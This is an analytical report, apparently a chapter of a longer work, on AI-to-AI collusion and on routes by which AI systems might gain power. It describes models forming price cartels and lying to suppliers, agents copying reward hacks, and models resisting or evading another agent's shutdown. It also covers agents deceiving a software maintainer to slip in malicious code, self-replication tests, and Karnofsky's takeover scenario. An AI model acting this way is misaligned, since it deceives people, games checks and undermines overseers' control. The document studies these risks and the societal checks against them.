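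Adding agents doesn't always make a system more capable. Anthropic found that groups of agents discovered about as many software flaws as single agents that processed the same amount of text. A group may still do better in a real attack, where it can act before the defenders respond.

### What helps and what gets in the way

AI systems have some advantages over people as partners for other AI systems. A developer can run thousands of copies of one model, and each copy can guess how the others would respond to an offer by considering how it would respond itself. Copies can send one another working code or the full history of a negotiation almost instantly. They may also share habits from training. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to other agents, and that this willingness played an important part in the Hugging Face attack.

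Copies of a model can have different aims if people give them different instructions. Anthropic put Claude agents to work on the same code and told each to convert it into a different programming language. These instructions put the agents in conflict. They tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to self-replicating malware, apparently without being told to.

AI systems also struggle to make promises that others can rely on. No court will enforce a secret deal to fix prices or deceive an employer. In theory, others could read a program's code to check that it will keep a promise, but an AI model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can yet interpret well enough to do this.

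AI agents that try to cooperate can still do it badly. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by AI agents. Ordinary coordination failures between agents could make a business lose money, and many of the businesses went bankrupt.

### Four kinds of cooperation

In assigned teamwork, a person or company tells AI agents to work together. The work may still be harmful. In a campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group had Claude split an espionage operation into harmless-looking tasks and give them to other Claude agents. Those other agents were in much the same position as the electrician and the courier in the server-room example.

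AI systems can also behave alike without communicating. If two shops ask copies of the same model what to charge for an umbrella, they may get the same answer, even if neither copy has any information about the other.

Collusion by agreement requires AI systems to exchange offers or promises. One AI system may also protect another from shutdown or a bad review, even though nobody asked it to and it gains nothing.

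An investigator can tell these apart by checking the instructions, then replaying the episode with one condition changed at a time.

| Kind | Did anyone assign it? | If the systems can't exchange messages | If there is nothing to gain later | If the other AI is not under threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned teamwork | Yes | The work suffers | Continues | Continues |
| Similar behaviour | No | Continues | Continues | Continues |
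| Agreed collusion | No | Breaks down | Breaks down | Continues |
| Protecting another AI | No | Continues, if the system knows about the threat | Continues | Stops |

Some cases fall between the rows of the table. Two pricing programs might keep their prices high without ever exchanging a message, because each has learned that the other will retaliate against a price cut. Economists call this tacit collusion. An investigator could test for it by forcing one program to lower its price and watching whether the other retaliates. If the programs had arrived at the same price independently, the other would not retaliate.

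### When price-fixing holds

Suppose two vending machines stand side by side and sell identical bottled water, which costs each seller $1 a bottle. A hundred people buy a bottle each day. They choose the cheaper machine, or split evenly if the prices match.

If both machines charge $3, each sells 50 bottles a day and makes a profit of $100. If one seller cuts its price to $2.90, it sells all 100 bottles and makes $190 that day. The other seller notices, a price war follows, and both end up charging $1.20 and making $10 a day each.

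Let C be the daily profit from colluding ($100), D the profit from undercutting ($190) and P the profit in the price war ($10). The discount factor, δ, is the value of a dollar of tomorrow's profit compared with a dollar of today's, like the fraction d in the earlier calculation about trade with AI systems. A seller that keeps the deal forever gets

C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ).

A seller that undercuts gets D once and P every day afterwards, which is worth D + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the deal is at least as good if

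C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P).

Here the threshold is 90/180, or 0.5, and almost any business values tomorrow's profit at more than half of today's. With ten machines, each would make only $20 a day from colluding and $2 in a price war, but undercutting would still bring in $190, so the threshold would rise to about 0.90.

Collusion also depends on how quickly sellers notice a price cut. Suppose δ is 0.95, which is high enough to sustain a deal among ten machines if they check one another's prices every day. If they check only once a week, a cheat gets seven days of extra profit before the price war starts, and the relevant factor falls to 0.95⁷, or about 0.70, which is too low to sustain the deal. Software that checks rivals' prices every minute can therefore keep a large cartel together where slower human sellers couldn't.

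Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee collusion, since a permanent price war is also stable. A known end date should prevent collusion, because on the last day there is no future profit to protect and everyone undercuts. Sellers who foresee this have no reason to keep prices high the day before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day.

### From pricing software to language models

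Much of the experimental work began with Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). The researchers had simple programs compete on price in a simulated market and learn by trial and error. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to collude, but they learned to charge more than competitive prices. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other punished it by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to the high price. This pattern distinguishes tacit collusion from coincidence. The learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, though, which is far too slow for a shop that changes its prices once a day.

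Language models need much less practice. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer's *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) found that agents based on GPT-4 soon settled on high prices in a similar market. The agents had instructions to pursue long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. Small changes in the wording affected how high the prices went.

Some evidence also comes from real markets. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues' *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024) studied German petrol stations. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose only after both appeared to have adopted pricing software. The researchers had to infer adoption from changes in how stations set prices, so the finding is only suggestive.

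### Cartels in Vending-Bench

Language models can also openly agree on prices with their rivals by email. In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Andon Labs' vending simulation, models fixed prices without being prompted to. They may trade and collaborate, but each is told that its score depends only on its own final bank balance.

In February 2026, the technology news site Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and months later denied having done so.

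In a later test, Claude Opus 5 played against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and all three could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. In the formula's terms, it persuaded the others to accept C and then tried to get D. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its competitive games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

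Because the game has a known end date, strictly rational players would not have colluded at all. But people also cooperate in such experiments, and models trained on human writing may have learned to do the same.

Later models have behaved differently. Andon Labs reports that Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 didn't collude either. All three had a reason to collude, since they finished the competitive games with 12 to 27 percent less money than when they ran a machine alone.

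All three still lied to suppliers, so a model can evidently stop fixing prices without becoming honest in its other dealings. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower amounts. In another run, it claimed to be paying $1.00 for sodas that cost it $1.35, and the new supplier matched the false price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made up the number on purpose.

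Training seems to explain much of the variation. According to Anderson, Anthropic blamed Claude's cartels and threats on business training and on training to resist exploitation by other agents. Anthropic left out both kinds of training for Claude Opus 4.8, and Anderson writes that the behaviour disappeared. Andon Labs, in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), also called Opus 4.8 an improvement, but described the newer Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the deceptive and power-seeking behaviour that earlier Claude models had shown in the simulation.

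Opus 4.8's reasons for declining to collude are not very reassuring. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, it describes colluding with a rival as "risky and probably against the rules", whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics. Opus 4.8 also considered what punishments the simulation might contain. A model that avoids price-fixing only to escape punishment might fix prices in a real market where it expected none.

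### How cheating spreads

Bad behaviour can also spread among agents that never make a deal. One form of it is reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this spread in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the visible tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. Every agent had instructions not to tailor its code to particular tests, and to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer the test required.

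Agents on a team could read a shared record of their teammates' code. In most experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat in this record. The figures below come from several experiments, all with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
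| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Some cheating began without a planted example. In one experiment with live teams, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Nobody had told them to cheat, but Vaid traced the cheating to a sentence stating that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests, which cheating would achieve. When he gave single agents that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who didn't receive it.

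An accepted cheat may act as permission, but it also shows agents a method that works, so it is hard to tell why they copy it. The effect of the labels supports the first explanation, but something else must have influenced the many agents that copied rejected cheats. An endorsement from the cheater made no difference in the team chat, where 53 of 84 agents cheated with it and 54 without it. A misaligned agent might therefore recruit others more easily by leaving a working trick in a shared file than by arguing for it.

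Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one persistent cheater in each network and labelled none of the work as accepted. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three more rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share of agents that cheated reached only 12 percent.

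The timing of warnings mattered. When an honest agent warned its team about a cheat that had no label yet, 20 percent of the other agents went on to cheat, compared with 82 percent when the cheat was already accepted.

The habit did not always last. Within the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. Restarting agents with a clean history may remove much of what they have picked up from one another.

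The study covered six frontier models, but about 80 percent of the agents were GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This result may not hold for other Claude models, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All the tasks were programming problems, and copying a trick to pass a test is very different from helping another system gain power.

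Google DeepMind saw a similar pattern without planting a cheat. It told 100 agents working on mathematical proofs not to cheat, but 14 percent did, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. One agent discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem to make an unproven statement trivially true. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques. The agents had honestly solved 37 problems before this, and they used the trick to clear the remaining 34 in 27 minutes.

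### Protecting other models

An auditing system might also cover for another AI without copying its behaviour. Yujin Potter and colleagues reported in 2026 that models sometimes resist the shutdown of other AI agents, a behaviour they call peer preservation. An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the same models.

In one scenario, a model graded another agent's work, knowing that a failing score would lead to that agent's shutdown. The researchers chose work that deserved to fail. In other scenarios, the model could change a setting to disable the shutdown, or copy the other agent's weights to a different server when its instructions were only to move recent files. The researchers didn't ask the models to protect anyone, but they provided a history of the model's past work with the other agent, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

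Models favoured the other agent at all three levels of trust, and usually more so when the history was good. The replication found an effect in the same direction as the original study but did not confirm its size. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original figures, while Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and history.

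The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, this made no significant difference, which is strong evidence against the idea that current models are loyal to AI systems as a group. Their behavior seems more like a manager's reluctance to give a friendly colleague a bad review.

In 99 percent of the transcripts where Kimi K2.5 broke its instructions, it recognised the conflict and gave a reason for going ahead, so these were not simple misunderstandings. Some Claude models instead openly refused to do the task because they considered the shutdown unethical. An open refusal also gets in the way of human control, but at least people know about it.

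Training doesn't always remove the tendency. In OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, the combined rate of four kinds of misconduct stayed about the same across three stages of training. The model copied weights less often, but it more often behaved well only when monitored. A developer that tested only for weight copying would have thought the problem was going away.

For the ministry, the auditor's past work with the supply system matters more than whether the auditor is an AI. An AI that had worked well with the supply system for six months would be a poor choice. A new copy with no memory of that work should be less biased, though models in the experiments also protected agents they had little reason to trust.

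### Would AI systems check one another?

Holden Karnofsky worries that AI systems with aims of their own might side with one another against people. They could do this even if their aims differed. One might want computing power to prove theorems and another to trade stocks, but both would benefit if people could no longer switch them off. The opposing view is that systems with different aims would keep one another in check. Each could gain by exposing the others' plans, and none could be sure of getting its share after a victory. The Tlaxcalans, for example, helped the Spanish defeat the Aztecs and then came under Spanish rule.

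Each side of this dispute depends on what AI systems expect to gain from joining a plan or exposing it. Suppose three AI systems could seize resources worth 90 and have agreed to divide them equally. The attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, and failure leaves them with nothing, so joining is worth 15 to each. If people offer a reward worth 20 for exposing the plan, a system does better by reporting it. But if it expects people to believe the report and act on it only half the time, reporting is worth 10, and joining is the better choice.

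Copies of one model are likely to make the same choice. If each system has a 10 percent chance of reporting a plan, the chance that none of them reports it is 35 percent for ten systems that decide independently, but 90 percent for ten copies that always make the same choice. The copies could also all be honest, but people would be relying on the character of one model instead of ten.

The evidence so far gives some support to both sides. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the price agreement it had proposed. In Vaid's experiment, the AI reviewer was the same model as the agents it checked, yet it approved only one of 172 cheats. About 24 percent of the DeepMind agents acted as whistleblowers, according to tbreak, a technology site. They audited false proofs, warned other agents and filed complaints. But they had no way to stop the cheating, so it continued.

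In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, nobody has yet found evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. This may be because only agents already looking for ways to cheat were likely to find the message board. Anderson also warns that if training rewards behaviour that a monitor is supposed to catch, models may learn to hide it or collude with the monitor.

It seems reasonable to hope that AI systems will check one another when they come from different developers, have different tasks, and can report to people who will act on what they report. There seems to be much less reason to hope for this when thousands of copies of one model work in the same company. This arrangement is likely to be common because buying one model is simpler than buying ten.

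Rivalry among AI systems also wouldn't guarantee that people stayed in control. The Claude agents with conflicting instructions held one another back, but they did it by using malware in code that their users presumably wanted to keep. Rivals can also settle their differences in ways that harm someone else. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria each feared that the others would grow too strong. They preserved the balance of power by dividing Poland among themselves, and by 1795 it no longer existed as a state.

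## How these routes differ from code and hardware

An AI system that breaks into a server doesn't need the owner's agreement, and one that controls a robot doesn't have to pay a worker. Technical routes are attractive mainly because they avoid people, who can refuse, ask questions or call the police. But most of these routes still eventually require somebody's building, electricity or signature.

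### Four technical routes

Britain's AI Security Institute measures models' hacking ability by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that this task length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and that the two newest models were ahead of the trend. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. The network had no active defences, and the testers had given the model initial access.

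An AI system could also improve its own abilities, largely through software and experiments. Using METR's data, AISI estimated that the length of ordinary software tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every 4.2 months. But AI research requires more than coding. Someone also has to choose the experiments and supply a great deal of computing power, and a system could use its developer's computers only if the developer allowed it or failed to notice.

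Inventing a decisive technology means developing a weapon, manufacturing method or other advance that no opponent could match. In December 2025, AISI reported that every frontier model it tested beat human experts at working out what had gone wrong in biology and chemistry experiments. The best model scored almost 90 percent higher than the experts. The models were answering written questions, and a person would still have to carry out the experiments.

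An AI system that controlled robots or infrastructure could act in the physical world without hiring anyone. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several American cities, although people clean and repair them. As for infrastructure, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

### The routes compared

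| | Social routes | Technical routes |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days to years, because people have to read, meet and decide | Minutes for some break-ins, but often years for a new technology |
| What the AI needs first | Money, a believable identity or something people want | A flaw to exploit, or computing, laboratories and machines |
| Human consent | People must agree at almost every step, though they may not know the purpose | A break-in needs none; research and construction usually do |
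| Visibility | In plain sight, but looks like ordinary business | Hidden until someone notices odd traffic, missing money or a new factory |
| Legality | Often legal | Hacking is a crime; research and automation are mostly legal |
| Reversibility | People can quit or cancel, unless they have come to depend on the AI | Owners can repair a computer, but nobody can uninvent a weapon |
| Who can stop it | Customers, staff, banks, courts, voters | Software maintainers, hosting companies, chip suppliers, armed forces |
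| What limits growth | Customers, trust and people's time | Vulnerable computers, chips, electricity and time for experiments |

The technical routes differ from one another almost as much as they differ from the social ones. Hacking is fast and illegal, whereas developing a new manufacturing method may take many people years of lawful laboratory work. An AI system can also do its own part of a social route quickly. Luna, the agent with the San Francisco shop, could offer someone a job after a short call, but it then had to wait for its staff to come to work.

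How long an AI system keeps what it gains matters as much as how fast it gains it. Suppose one system breaks into 1,000 servers in a day. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 industry figure that the typical company takes ten days to notice an intruder. If owners find and clean half of the remaining servers every ten days, the intruder has 125 left after 30 days and about one after 100. Now suppose another system rents ten servers a month with money it has earned, and nobody objects. After 100 days it has 33.

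If the hacker kept breaking into ten new servers a day, its total would level off at about 150, because it would then be losing ten a day as well. If owners found only 1 percent of its hacked servers each day, it could hold 1,000. So whether theft beats renting depends heavily on how quickly owners notice the break-ins.

### Patching software and warning people

On 17 July 2026, the makers of WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites, released an emergency fix for a serious flaw. Attackers were using the flaw about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). Attackers can study a fix to locate the flaw, but they may not need one. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a programmer who told his AI agents roughly what a flaw was about, and they found it before a public fix was available.

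The defenders were fast too. WordPress automatically forced the fix onto sites, and Wordfence's *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026) estimated that most sites were probably no longer vulnerable, despite the large number of attacks.

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that researchers and companies had disclosed more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by 13 November, over twice the total for 2025. Outages that month at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and America's aviation regulator suggested that rushed repairs were breaking things. But the paper also mentions a report that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, saw signs that the surge in AI-prompted repairs had peaked. If AI helps defenders find most of the serious flaws before attackers do, hacking could become a harder route to power.

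People can't receive automatic updates as software can. A bank can warn its customers about a new fraud, but each of them has to read the warning and remember it at the right moment. People do have an advantage over computers because they aren't identical. A flaw in one version of WordPress exists on every site that runs that version, while a story that fools one landlord may make the next one suspicious. People also talk to each other, and they can stop cooperating without waiting for a specialist to explain what went wrong.

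These defences work only if people think something is wrong. When a company run by an AI system wins its tenth contract by doing good work, it has exploited no flaw, and its customers have no reason to warn anyone. A security team knows what to do when it finds an intruder on a server, but there is no equivalent response to a supplier that has gradually become too important to replace.

### How the routes feed each other

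An AI system can combine these routes. It can buy computing with honestly earned money and use deception to open the account that pays for it. It can break into a system and find private messages to use for blackmail. When it meets a technical barrier, it can turn to a person for help, as GPT-4 did with the CAPTCHA in the 2023 test.

An AI system could also pay workers with stolen money, but probably not for long. If the bank reversed the payment, the electrician in the server-room example would have worked for nothing and would want to tell the police about the job. An AI system that needs the same workers every month therefore has a practical reason to pay them with money that nobody will try to recover.

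AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a real attempt to combine the routes. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise with several models, giving them open internet access and turning off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code. Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later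 agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. Faulty instructions in some runs made the task look impossible by the intended method, but agents also misbehaved in some runs without that fault. AISI has found no resulting harm, and it can't yet say to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional test. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out this type of unauthorised attack in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

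In the July case, the agent had written its code but needed one person's approval. This step was a weak point in both the agent's plan and the defence, which depended on a maintainer paying attention. If the maintainer had been tired or in a hurry, technical barriers might not have stopped the code.

### Karnofsky's scenario

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a mixed route in detail in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He argued that AI systems could overpower humanity through their numbers, even if they were not much cleverer than people. He compared them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

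He assumed that around 2036 a company would build the first human-level AI, meaning one that could do more or less anything a person can do while working remotely at a computer. He supposed that training it would take 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ a second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10³⁰/10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each, more than 100 times the number of people in America's armed forces.

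| Step | Route |
|---|---|
| A company runs hundreds of millions of copies because they are profitable | Social |
| The copies earn money, which pays for more hardware | Social |
| They find ways to run more copies on the same hardware | Technical |
| They behave well while businesses and armies come to use them widely | Social |
| They recruit human allies through deception, threats or honest promises | Social |
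| The allies rent servers and acquire property where the copies are safe from shutdown | Social |
| Alternatively, the copies exploit security holes and secretly use the company's own servers | Technical |
| From this base, they build robots and weapons and break into computers worldwide | Technical |
| AI systems elsewhere join them, and together they overpower humanity | Technical, with cooperation among AI systems |

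Most of the steps up to the safe property, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", depend on people, while the later ones rely mainly on machines. A human ally would officially own the headquarters, so the authorities would find it hard to detect. By the time they understood what it was, it might have enough weapons and human supporters to make them hesitate to attack it, as they might with a small country.

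Karnofsky also considered a world in which people ran only a few human-level systems. He thought this could be dangerous too, because a single system that escaped would have little competition for computing power. It could break into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, then recruit allies to rent more servers. Outsiders might see only a group of people renting servers for financial trading.

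The date and the number of copies reflect what people expected in 2022. Karnofsky took his figures from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's report on future computing needs. He chose an early date because he found it helpful to imagine human-level AI arriving fairly soon, and noted that a later date would have given more copies. He also simplified the example by having one system arrive all at once. Several developers have instead released increasingly capable models over years, so people have had far more warning and practice than in his example.

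The number of copies also depends on how much computing each one needs. If a copy needed 100 times as much as he assumed, the same hardware would run three million copies. The higher requirement may be closer to the truth for difficult work, since models often do better when they can think for longer. AISI let models process up to 100 million tokens, or pieces of text, in its simulated attacks and found that more would probably have helped. But three million skilled workers would still outnumber the staff of the world's largest company, so the argument would hold even if his assumption were that far off.

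Karnofsky's assumption that the copies would make a great deal of money through research and financial trading looks weaker. Hundreds of millions of new remote workers would compete with one another for customers, and their income could fall towards their running costs, as in the growth formula. Karnofsky also set aside the question of why so many systems would want to overthrow humanity together, and asked only what would follow if they did.

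Critics object that the scenario leaves out governments. At 2021 prices, 10³⁰ calculations would have cost about $10 trillion, roughly a tenth of the world's annual output. Computing has become cheaper since then, but a project close to that size would probably involve a state. The state might use the copies for weapons, mining and surveillance before commercial research, and a rival might sabotage the project before it was finished. Critics also doubt that any organisation could find useful work for 100 million new staff within a year, because new products still need physical trials, regulatory approval and buyers.

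These objections complicate the scenario but don't necessarily make it safer. A government worried about sabotage would put its AI systems in guarded buildings with their own power supply, which is close to what Karnofsky meant by a headquarters. The AI systems wouldn't have to deceive a landlord, because a defence ministry would provide the site. They would have to keep the ministry's trust, and secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to notice if that trust was misplaced.

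### Copies that pay their own way

A smaller version of this scenario has been easier to test. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), from the group that became METR, defined autonomous replication and adaptation. A system has this ability to the extent that it can make money, use money or other resources to get more computing power, and install and improve itself on new machines. The definition doesn't require the system to steal its own weights, since someone else might already have leaked them.

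In 2024, METR examined what could happen if AI agents spread outside anyone's control, which it called rogue replication. It found no decisive barrier to the agents spreading in large numbers. It thought they might earn money through email fraud and buy chips through shell companies, so even this apparently technical threat relied on deceiving people.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) notes that METR, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all include self-replication in their accounts of dangerous autonomy. Air and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Anthropic have since given self-replication a smaller role in their safety policies.

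Later tests suggest the necessary skills have improved quickly. AISI tested models on 11 simplified tasks related to self-replication, including passing a bank's identity checks and buying computing from a cloud provider. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models had passed 60 percent by summer 2025. They were better at getting money and computing than at installing copies and keeping them running. In May 2026, Air and colleagues showed that models could break into test machines and set up working copies of an AI model there. However, the machines were deliberately weak and lacked ordinary defences, and the researchers had told the models which ones to attack.

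AISI found that models were relatively good at obtaining money, but almost every agent in the business tests lost money, probably because the tests measured different things. An agent can pass an identity check or complete a simplified money-making task without having to find a customer every week.

An agent running on stolen computing power would avoid most of its running costs, so it could survive without customers. But it would have to keep finding new machines as owners removed it from the old ones. Few computers on the internet have chips powerful enough to run a capable model, and their owners tend to notice when someone else is using their expensive chips.

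*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copies would also evolve, because those that were better at hiding or making money would outcompete the rest. Evolution requires copies to differ and to pass on their differences. Copies of one model would differ mainly in their instructions and records, unless they could retrain themselves. Competition also wouldn't necessarily favour the most criminal copies. A copy that did reliable work for customers might outlast one that sent fraudulent emails and attracted the attention of the police.

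An agent might find it easier to stay inside the company that built it, where the computers are already running. METR studied this possibility at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to URIBurner's summary of the study, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but couldn't make them very resistant to a determined shutdown. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* traces the motive for such operations to training that rewards models for appearing to solve a problem by any means available. An agent might therefore take extra computing power to finish a task, with no wish to escape.

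Even a large population of rogue copies would be a long way from a takeover. Chip makers and cloud companies could deny them access to most computing power, and legitimate users would have far more of it. At first, the copies would be a persistent nuisance, similar to organised crime. They would become much more dangerous if they found a sponsor, or if their abilities kept improving faster than people could remove the copies.

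### Which route matters more?

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky emphasise technology. In their view, a system much more intelligent than people would see its dependence on them as a weakness and end it as soon as it could. But their route may also begin with a person. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky imagined an AI system that uses payment, blackmail or a false story to get someone to do a small amount of laboratory work, which helps it reach advanced nanotechnology and stop needing people.

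Paul Christiano puts more weight on the economy. If AI already runs much of business and government before any system can make such a breakthrough, the influence it has gained there may decide the outcome. Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes an extreme version, in which algorithm-run banks lend to algorithm-run companies that sell only to one another. They build mines, roads and factories, and measured growth is healthy, but none of this activity serves a human need. No machine has to attack anyone, but the companies would somehow have to stop relying on human customers, and the AI-run businesses tested so far can barely find any.

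Critics who emphasise geopolitics think both accounts neglect states, which have armies. A state can seize a company's servers or a laboratory's invention, cut off the electricity, and forbid its citizens to trade with an AI system. On this view, the most important question is how much governments come to rely on AI while they compete with one another.

The three positions differ partly because they rest on different assumptions about how quickly AI will go from being useful to no longer needing people. If this takes only a few weeks, companies and ministries will have little time to become dependent on AI, and technology will matter most. If it takes ten years, AI systems will have entered most institutions before any AI can act alone. AI has already been useful for several years while still needing people for most physical work, which supports Christiano's view of the early part of this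 process. It doesn't show how quickly the last part will go, because AI could depend on human workers for a long time and then suddenly stop needing them.

Some future observations would help settle the dispute. The case for technology would be stronger if one developer's system moved far ahead of the others, if AI-designed machines worked without long series of experiments, or if factories began building and repairing robots without human staff. Christiano's view would gain support if AI-run businesses made steady profits without a sponsor, or if companies tried to switch off their AI systems and found they couldn't operate without them. The geopolitical view would be more plausible if governments took over the leading AI projects and moved them to military sites, or if rival states began attacking one another's data centres.

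AI is currently better at breaking into computer networks than at running a business. Mythos Preview could complete an attack on a simulated company network in May, while six months later a newer Claude model couldn't run a small business at a profit. A misaligned system that tried to gain power today would therefore probably get further at first by hacking. Keeping what it gained would be harder, since people still own the buildings, pay for the electricity and can disconnect the machines. Until that changes, a system will need at least some people to cooperate with it, or to see no reason to object, if it is to last. If robots take over building and maintaining the machines, it may no longer need people's cooperation or tolerance.

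## Checks that banks, firms, courts and governments can apply

An AI system that seeks power through people needs their cooperation, and they can refuse. A bank can decline to open an account, a landlord can turn down a tenant, and a contractor can stop answering messages. But people refuse only when they see a reason to, and an AI system doing ordinary business gives them few reasons. Identity checks and disclosure rules can give people reasons to refuse, while spending limits and liability reduce the harm when people cooperate anyway. Lawmakers designed many of these checks for money launderers, fraudsters and cartels, so some suit AI systems better than others.

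### Identity and ownership

A US bank must collect a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify who the customer is. When a company opens its first account, the bank must also identify anyone who owns at least a quarter of it and one person who runs it. EU banks follow similar rules. In China, people must give their real names to open a bank account or get a phone number, and since November 2024 many companies have had to report their ultimate owners to the authorities.

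An agent without human help has no passport, so these rules stop it unless it lies. They would also hinder a company with no human members, because the bank asks for the name of a person in charge.

Identity checks have become easier to cheat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, concluded that models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. But the evidence came from models available in early 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7, and later models are much more capable. In November 2024, the US Treasury's financial crime unit had already warned banks that fraudsters were using AI-made images to pass identity checks.

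Identity checks work less well against a person who willingly fronts for an AI system than against a forged passport. Someone who opens an account in their own name passes every check, and criminals already recruit people to do this. Ownership registers have the same weakness. If the front owns all the shares, the register correctly lists them as the owner but has no place to record that software makes the decisions. Since November 2025, Britain has required new company directors to verify their identities, which catches invented directors but not real people who are paid to take the role. An AI agent could also register its company somewhere with looser rules, such as the US.

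### A person who answers for the agent

If an agent harms someone, the victim needs to know whose agent it was. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend giving each agent a verifiable identity, with credentials that expire and that show who authorised the agent and what it may do. Their report is a companion to the *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities by scientists, companies and governments. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its web requests cryptographically, so a website can confirm where they came from.

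Official rules are at an early stage. China's internet regulator has called for a central register where people could look up an agent's developer and how it operates. Singapore's government has published guidance advising organisations to track each agent and establish who is accountable for it. The US standards agency, NIST, started an initiative on agent standards in 2026. The EU AI Act's transparency rules for high-risk systems have similar aims, but they don't cover every agent.

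These identities work best when agents disclose them. A misaligned agent can present itself as a person, and a website would notice only if it demanded proof of humanity from every visitor without an agent identity. Even honest systems cause difficulties, as Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues acknowledge, because an agent may create helpers and delete them minutes later.

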